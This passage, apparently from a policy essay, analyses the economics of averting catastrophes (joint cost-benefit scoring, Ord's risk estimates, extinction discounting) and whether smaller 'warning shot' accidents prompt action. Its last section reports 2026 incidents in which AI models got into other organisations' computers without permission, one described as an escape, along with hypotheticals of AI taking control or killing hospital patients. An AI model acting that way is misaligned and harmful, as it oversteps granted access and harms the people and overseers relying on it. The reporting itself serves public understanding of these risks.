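Nordhaus is right that the theorem doesn't justify unlimited spending, but Weitzman's distrust of any single estimate of a catastrophe's cost is also justified. Their disagreement matters most for expensive remedies. If a remedy is cheap enough to be worth buying even when analysts count only moderate losses, they can decide to buy it without knowing how bad the worst case is. Better data can also narrow the disagreement. Weitzman worried less about asteroids than about climate change, partly because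 astronomers can measure orbits and count past collisions.

### Judging catastrophes together

Economists could go wrong by considering one catastrophe at a time, even if they agreed on every probability and loss. Martin and Pindyck (2015) point out in *Averting Catastrophes* that a very large project changes how rich society is. People who have already given up a third of their consumption to prevent a pandemic will find the next sacrifice harder.

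In one of their examples, society faces three catastrophes. Averting the first is worth 50% of consumption and costs 33%. Averting each of the other two is worth 37.5% and costs 20%. Each project is worth more than it costs. But averting the first two together is worth only about 62% of consumption, rather than the 87.5% their separate values add up to, because consumption given up to avert one catastrophe can't also be given up to avert the other.

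To find the best combination, Martin and Pindyck convert each project's worth *w* and cost *τ*, both as fractions of consumption, into utility. When risk aversion is 2, the formulas are

*B* = *w* ÷ (1 − *w*) and *K* = *τ* ÷ (1 − *τ*)

Society should choose the combination with the highest score, where

score = (1 + the sum of the *B*s) ÷ (the product of the (1 + *K*)s)

Benefits therefore add up, while costs multiply.

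| Catastrophes averted | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.00 |
| Second only | 1.6 ÷ 1.25 | 1.28 |
| First only | 2 ÷ 1.5 | 1.33 |
| All three | 3.2 ÷ 2.34 | 1.37 |
| First and second | 2.6 ÷ 1.875 | 1.39 |
| Second and third | 2.2 ÷ 1.56 | 1.41 |

A government that could afford only one project should avert the first catastrophe. If it can afford more, it does best by averting the second and third but not the first, so starting with the best single project would lead it to choose the wrong set. With many catastrophes, the only way to find the best set is to compare every combination.

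Martin and Pindyck also tried the rule on seven real dangers, using what they call rough numbers. With a risk aversion of 2, society should avert pandemics, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. At 4, it should avert the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. Some of the inputs are little more than guesses, including a cost of 2% of consumption for preventing pandemics.

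On their figures, though, averting too many catastrophes is a much smaller mistake than averting none. At a risk aversion of 2, averting all seven leaves society about 1% worse off, measured in consumption, than averting the best five, while averting none leaves it 22% worse off.

The American Economic Association's *Does cost-benefit analysis apply to catastrophic events?* (2015) raises the practical objection that a full account of every possible disaster may be too difficult to produce. Most decisions don't need one. By Martin and Pindyck's formula, if each project costs 0.01% of consumption and is worth 0.02%, a government could fund about 5,000 of them before the next one did more harm than good. If each costs 1.5% and is worth 2%, it should stop at 17. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis is therefore good enough for a telescope or a vaccine programme, but not for several projects that each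 cost a few per cent of the economy.

After the BP oil spill of 2010, the American judge Richard Posner suggested that people put off prevention because it costs money now and nobody knows when the disaster will come, according to Maclean's' *Getting around to disaster prevention*. They are especially likely to delay when the damage seems repairable, when the people in charge have short time horizons, and when nobody can put an objective probability on the risk. There are also so many possible disasters that addressing them all would mean "bankrupting the world many times over".

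That is a good reason to choose between remedies, but not to postpone them all. Posner's first condition also fails for the very largest catastrophes, because nobody could repair the damage after human extinction.

### What standard methods already justify

Some advocates of more spending argue that the methods governments already use for road safety justify doing far more to prevent catastrophes, with no need for a new theory. They start from estimates that the philosopher Toby Ord made in 2020. He considered existential catastrophes, which permanently destroy humanity's prospects, and put the chance of one over the next century at 10% from artificial intelligence and 3% from engineered pandemics. He put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 5%.

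If the three risks are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is about 17% over the century, or 1.85% in a decade. The advocates assume such an event would kill at least 5 billion of the world's 9 billion people. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying this way within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

They propose spending up to $400 billion over a decade on measures such as prototype vaccines, safer laboratories, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They assume that this would reduce the ten-year risk by 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85% to 1.75%. The calculation for the United States then goes as follows:

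- A cut of 0.1 points in the risk of an event that kills five-ninths of people saves about 181,500 American lives on average.
- At $7 million a life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the benefit arrives only after ten years, it is worth $646 billion today at a discount rate of 7%.

The benefit-cost ratio is about 1.6. About 79% of the benefit goes to Americans already alive. That share is worth $510 billion, which still exceeds the cost, so the argument does not depend on caring about future generations or people in other countries. If the programme cut the risk by 0.5 points, the ratio would be about 8. If the calculation also used a 3% discount rate and valued each life at $11.8 million, the ratio would be about 20.

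The 0.1 points is the least well-supported number, because nobody has measured how much these programmes would reduce the risk. To break even, the programme needs a reduction of about 0.06 points, which means preventing a catastrophe in roughly one decade out of 1,600. That is a small reduction, but it is hard to tell whether a programme would achieve it. Ord's figures are also judgements, and they don't quite match the event in the calculation. A full-scale nuclear war might kill fewer than 5 billion people, and an AI system could take control permanently without killing everyone. On the other hand, the calculation ignores the smaller disasters that the same spending might prevent.

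Critics also object that some projects could be poor even if the average ratio is 1.6. If half the money returned three times the amount spent and the other half returned 0.2 times, the average would still be 1.6, but a government should fund only the first half. The case for spending the whole $400 billion is therefore weaker than the case for funding only the best projects.

The programme is also easier to justify for large, rich countries. Britain has about a fifth of America's population and values a life at about £2 million. If it paid for the whole programme and counted only British lives, the benefits would be roughly a tenth of the cost. Countries could share the bill, but they would first have to agree to, and such agreement has been slow for pandemics.

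Others think the usual methods value prevention too little, because extinction would also prevent countless future lives. A government that gave those lives full weight might ask people today to make very large sacrifices, which voters would be unlikely to accept. The extra spending might also achieve less than it seems, because each measure leaves less risk for the next to remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance this decade that an engineered pathogen starts an outbreak, and a 10% chance that the outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1%. If safer research halved the first chance and early detection halved the second, either one alone would remove half a percentage point, but adding the other would remove only another quarter of a point.

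Some remedies, such as refuges where a few survivors could rebuild, do little for most people alive today. Governments could still pay for them if citizens wanted to help future generations. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 each per year, the total would be $1.65 billion.

### Remedies in a richer world

Economic growth should eventually make some remedies worth buying even if people's values don't change. An asteroid would destroy more in a richer world, but finding and deflecting it need not cost much more. If a remedy has a benefit-cost ratio of 0.5, its cost stays fixed, and the losses it would prevent grow by 3% a year, the ratio will reach 1 in about 23 years. People who care especially about future generations could pay for the remedy sooner to provide protection in the meantime.

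Economic growth helps only if the cost of mitigation rises more slowly than the losses it would prevent. The cost of strengthening California's hospitals has risen faster than general inflation. Even a good ratio of prevented losses to cost doesn't guarantee action, as NASA's missed deadline for finding asteroids shows.

Economic growth may help least with dangers that people create themselves. The technical progress that makes an economy richer can also make it easier to build a weapon or engineer a disease. Restricting a dangerous technology also costs more as the industry around it grows. A safety rule that cuts an industry's output by 1% costs $1 billion a year when the industry produces $100 billion, and $10 billion when it produces $1 trillion. Waiting to become richer is therefore a better plan for asteroids than for engineered pathogens, though growth still makes one-off measures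 with a fixed price easier to afford.

### Does a higher risk of extinction weaken the case for prevention?

In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue that people who recognise a high risk of extinction have less reason to invest in the future, including in preventing extinction. The prospect of their own death also gives people a reason to prefer benefits now, but parents who care about their children can still value benefits that arrive after they die. Extinction would kill the children too, so caring about them gives parents no reason to value benefits that would arrive after it.

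In their model, if the population is constant and people care about their descendants as much as themselves, the only reason to discount the future is the annual risk of extinction, *M*. A benefit *t* years away keeps a fraction (1 − *M*)^*t* of its value. A benefit 50 years away keeps 95% of its value if *M* is 0.1%, 36% if *M* is 2%, and almost nothing if *M* is 20%.

The effect is small at the levels of risk discussed above. A 1.85% risk per decade is about 0.19% a year. Economists often use a discount rate of about 5% in models of the whole economy. Adding 0.19 percentage points would reduce the present value of $1 a year for 30 years from $15.37 to $15.05, about 2%. That reduction is far too small to explain why governments neglect these risks.

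At much higher levels, the paradox has more force. If the annual risk of extinction is constant, humanity's average remaining survival is 1 ÷ *M* years, so the value of reducing the risk depends on both the starting point and the size of the reduction:

| Annual risk before | Annual risk after | Average survival before | Average survival after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19% | 5 years | 5.3 years | 0.26 years |
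| 20% | 10% | 5 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| 20% | 1% | 5 years | 100 years | 95 years |
| 2% | 1% | 50 years | 100 years | 50 years |

Permanently cutting the annual risk by one percentage point adds about a quarter of a year to the expected time before a catastrophe if the risk starts at 20%, and 50 years if it starts at 2%. Halving the 20% risk adds only five years. But if the same money could cut the risk from 20% to 1%, it would add 95 years, nearly twice as much as going from 2% to 1%. So when the risk is high, small reductions can look futile even though a remedy that removed most of the risk would be worth more than it would be at a lower starting risk. Growiec and Prettner allow for this, accepting that people might still pay for a remedy they believed would work.

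Their model also assumes that the danger never passes. Suppose the risk is 20% this year and a government can reduce it by one percentage point for this year only. If the risk will stay at 20% every year, the reduction adds an average of 0.05 years of survival. If the risk will fall to 1% from next year, the same reduction adds an average of one year, because people who survive this year can expect another 100 years.

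## Will a smaller accident come first and prompt action?

The Dutch dammed their estuaries after the flood of 1953, and Texas made power plants prepare for cold after the blackout of 2021. Both could learn from a disaster because most people survived it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that we can't "see what happens, limit damages, and learn from experience" with dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, because the first event could leave no one to learn from it.

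Bostrom also gives two reasons to expect people to neglect threats to the whole species. Their attitudes to danger formed through long experience of epidemics, earthquakes and wars, none of which posed such a threat. Each country also has a reason to leave the work to others, as with the search for asteroids. He wants governments to look for new threats in advance and accept the cost of preventing them. Some builders of the first atomic bomb, for example, worried that testing it might set fire to the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but testing the bomb would not have been a safe way to find out.

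Governments can't treat every imaginable danger this way, because restricting a new technology also means losing its benefits. They are therefore tempted to wait for a smaller accident that shows which dangers are real. People who write about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) call such an accident a "warning shot".

### The odds of waiting

Suppose a society will act only after a smaller accident. Each year there is a probability *a* of such an accident and a probability *b* of the catastrophe itself, and each accident has a probability *h* of prompting effective action. The chance that the society acts before the catastrophe is roughly

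*a* × *h* ÷ (*a* × *h* + *b*)

If *a* is 6% and *b* is 1%, a society that heeds every accident has an 86% chance of acting in time. The chance falls to 75% if it heeds half of them, and to 50% if it heeds one in six. If the remedy then takes ten years to put in place, there is a further 10% chance that the catastrophe happens during the work.

Small asteroids hit the Earth far more often than large ones, so people can expect something like the Chelyabinsk explosion well before a global disaster. An engineered pathogen might cause a global disaster with no smaller accident before it. AI companies build weaker systems before stronger ones, so smaller accidents will probably come first, but people may learn little from them about what a much stronger system would do.

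### What makes an accident prompt action

An accident is more likely to prompt action against a larger danger if people can tell what caused it, if it suggests that worse could follow, and if a remedy is ready. The anger it causes also has to lead to that remedy and not to something else.

The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986 met these conditions fairly well. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later, and the Soviet Union soon had to admit where it came from. Both sides in the Cold War already belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had experts who could draft a treaty. Promising to warn each other about nuclear accidents and to help in emergencies was much cheaper than rebuilding reactors, and within five months countries had agreed on a binding treaty for each.

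Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, compare three other crises:

| Crisis | Cause | Institutions ready to act | International result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking crisis, 2007–08 | Well understood | Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 | Stricter capital rules for banks and a new Financial Stability Board |
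| WannaCry, 2017, malicious software that infected over 200,000 computers in a day | A known software flaw | Britain's new cyber security centre, but no international body | Very little, though Britain reformed its own response to cyberattacks |
| COVID-19 | Disputed | The WHO, which could not enforce its advice | A treaty that is not yet in force |

Chatham House concludes that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules when its cause is clear, it harms all the major powers about equally, people accept the experts' authority, and institutions for cooperation already exist. This is plausible, but three cases with known outcomes aren't enough to test it. For example, if the response to COVID-19 had gone well, the WHO, which existed long before the pandemic, might have served as an example of such an institution.

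A warning can also make people less cautious. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* (2026) notes that most Americans were only vaguely aware of Soviet technical advances until the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957. The launch alarmed them and led to a space race. An impressive feat by a dangerous AI system could likewise persuade governments to build a stronger one sooner.

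*Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI is especially unlikely to give a useful warning. The book is about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. A hostile superintelligence would not make a clumsy mistake that people could survive, so any warning would have to come from a weaker system. Companies could then blame the system's weakness. For example, if a terrorist tricked an AI into helping to make a pathogen, companies might say that a smarter AI would have seen through the trick.

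This argument depends on how quickly AI goes from clumsy to unstoppable. If moderately capable systems caused serious accidents for several years, people would have more chances to learn. The supplement also acknowledges that a minor accident could lead to a ban on superintelligence if officials already wanted one. It compares this to the American invasion of Iraq, which some officials had favoured before the September 11 attacks gave them an opportunity, although Iraq's government was largely unconnected with the attacks.

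### Should anyone wait for an AI accident?

Mengesha (2026) writes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that many researchers expect governments to impose strict and costly rules on AI only after a harmful incident or a near miss. The usual reason, given in *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that politicians find it hard to justify regulating an abstract and unlikely danger, but much easier to respond to a failure that has already happened.

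Mengesha worries that companies plan mostly for prevention, when even very reliable safeguards sometimes fail. Mengesha therefore proposes a public registry where AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would state in advance what they would do in particular emergencies. A company that then failed to act could forfeit a bond. The registry would cost far less than halting AI development, but companies may resist it because they prefer not to commit themselves in advance.

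Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, calls it callous to hope for a disaster that would make campaigning easier. She founded PauseAI US, which campaigns to pause development of the most advanced AI. She also thinks an accident would warn only people who already understood what it meant. In her imagined example, an AI system that runs hospital equipment kills several thousand intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest.

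Elmore's evidence is partly her own experience. She knew enough about language and computing to be alarmed when she first saw ChatGPT hold a conversation, and within months she left her job to campaign. Most people who used ChatGPT did not react this way. Floods also support her view, since most uninsured American households stay uninsured even after one hits their community. But California's earthquake laws owed more to a small profession with proposals ready than to a well-informed public, so preparing officials and experts may matter more than preparing the general public.

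A reply to Elmore's essay quotes the writer Gwern's objection that the idea of a warning shot is circular. People who say they will take a risk seriously after a warning shot seldom specify what would count as one. When something alarming happens without much harm, they can call it a minor bug that engineers have already fixed, just as people take reassurance from a harmless near miss. They could avoid this by writing down beforehand which events would change their minds.

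David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *Warning Shots: A Theory* (2026) that concern about AI can grow enough to prompt action without a disaster. He has watched it rise for more than 15 years, and very quickly since the start of 2026. Job losses could also turn voters against AI. In his view, the usual comparisons with past disasters are misleading because politicians mostly survived those, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill them too. Once politicians understand this, he expects them to treat the threat like a possible war.

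The ban on CFC sprays and the repair of the year-2000 computer bug support Krueger's claim that people can act before a disaster. His best comparison, nuclear weapons, is less encouraging. Governments understood the weapons' power before anyone had detonated one, and both the United States and the Soviet Union later said they wanted complete disarmament. They built thousands of warheads anyway because they could not agree on terms. Leaders can recognise a danger to themselves and still believe that letting a rival get ahead is more dangerous.

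Wilkinson and colleagues see the same obstacle to an international agreement on AI. The United States has little reason to restrict its own industry by treaty, and China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its companies' models. They think a crisis could break this deadlock by making inaction more damaging and leaving less time for objections. They do not want a crisis, but recommend preparing for one by drafting treaties in advance, giving national AI safety institutes emergency powers, and setting up private channels between rival governments.

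Chesterman and Hall (2026) argue in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* that governments should start building an international AI agency now. Both sides favour early preparation and differ mainly over how much governments will agree to before something goes wrong. An agency with few powers could be a sensible compromise, since Chernobyl showed how useful an existing institution can be.

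### The AI incidents of 2026

From July 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' computers without permission, mostly during tests. These incidents were more like near misses than disasters.

Some earlier warnings got much less attention. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) points out that hackers had already used AI to break into Mexican government agencies, with little political reaction. It suggests that the July incident stood out partly because the company responsible announced it and stressed that it mattered. A rival had described a similar escape in April, but it did so deep inside a 244-page document. On August 3, leaders of a House subcommittee asked OpenAI's chief executive for a briefing, and 15 state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records.

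Lawmakers had proposals for new laws almost immediately. On July 23, House members introduced a bill to require independent audits and incident reports from the largest developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes another that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. But none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). That month, Republican senators blocked attempts to speed up two AI safety bills.

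Companies moved faster. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged that month to slow the development of more capable models, and that OpenAI paused training of its strongest ones. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the pause ended on October 1, although the company still trains its most advanced models without live internet access. Even a voluntary pause can carry legal risk. Four subscribers to AI services sued over the pledges, alleging that the companies had broken competition law by slowing down together.

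On September 29, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord that commits the companies to internal controls and outside auditors. Earlier in the month he had called warnings about AI safety a "hoax". In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents about the incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, as Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

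States also acted. California passed laws to certify independent AI evaluators and register auditors, but legislators had introduced both bills in 2025, before the incidents. Florida asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). These eight complaints are mainly about harm to ChatGPT's users, so they are weak evidence that the states were reacting to the break-ins.

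Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, according to Reuters. The Commission has been able to restrict models and fine their makers since August (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, 2026). Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, which might cover the tests in question.

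| Response | Does it bind the companies? |
|---|---|
| Pledges to slow down and OpenAI's pause | No |
| White House accord | No |
| Bills in Congress | Only if they become law |
| California's laws | Yes, but they deal with who checks AI systems more than with what companies may build |
| Federal Trade Commission subpoenas | Yes, but only to produce documents |
| Florida's request to the court | Only if the court grants it |
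| European Commission's reported investigations | Not yet, but they could lead to fines or restrictions |

The incidents prompted a large reaction without a deadly accident, which supports Krueger. But the fastest responses were voluntary, and no response in the table has yet forced a company to stop training a model. This fits the view that costly rules need a more harmful event. Five months is too short a time to be sure, though, since Congress took 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act after the Exxon Valdez spill.

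The politics may also be changing. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed on them. Some of those voters may have been thinking of electricity bills rather than AI escaping control. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists the inquiries into AI companies that lawmakers have promised once the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027.
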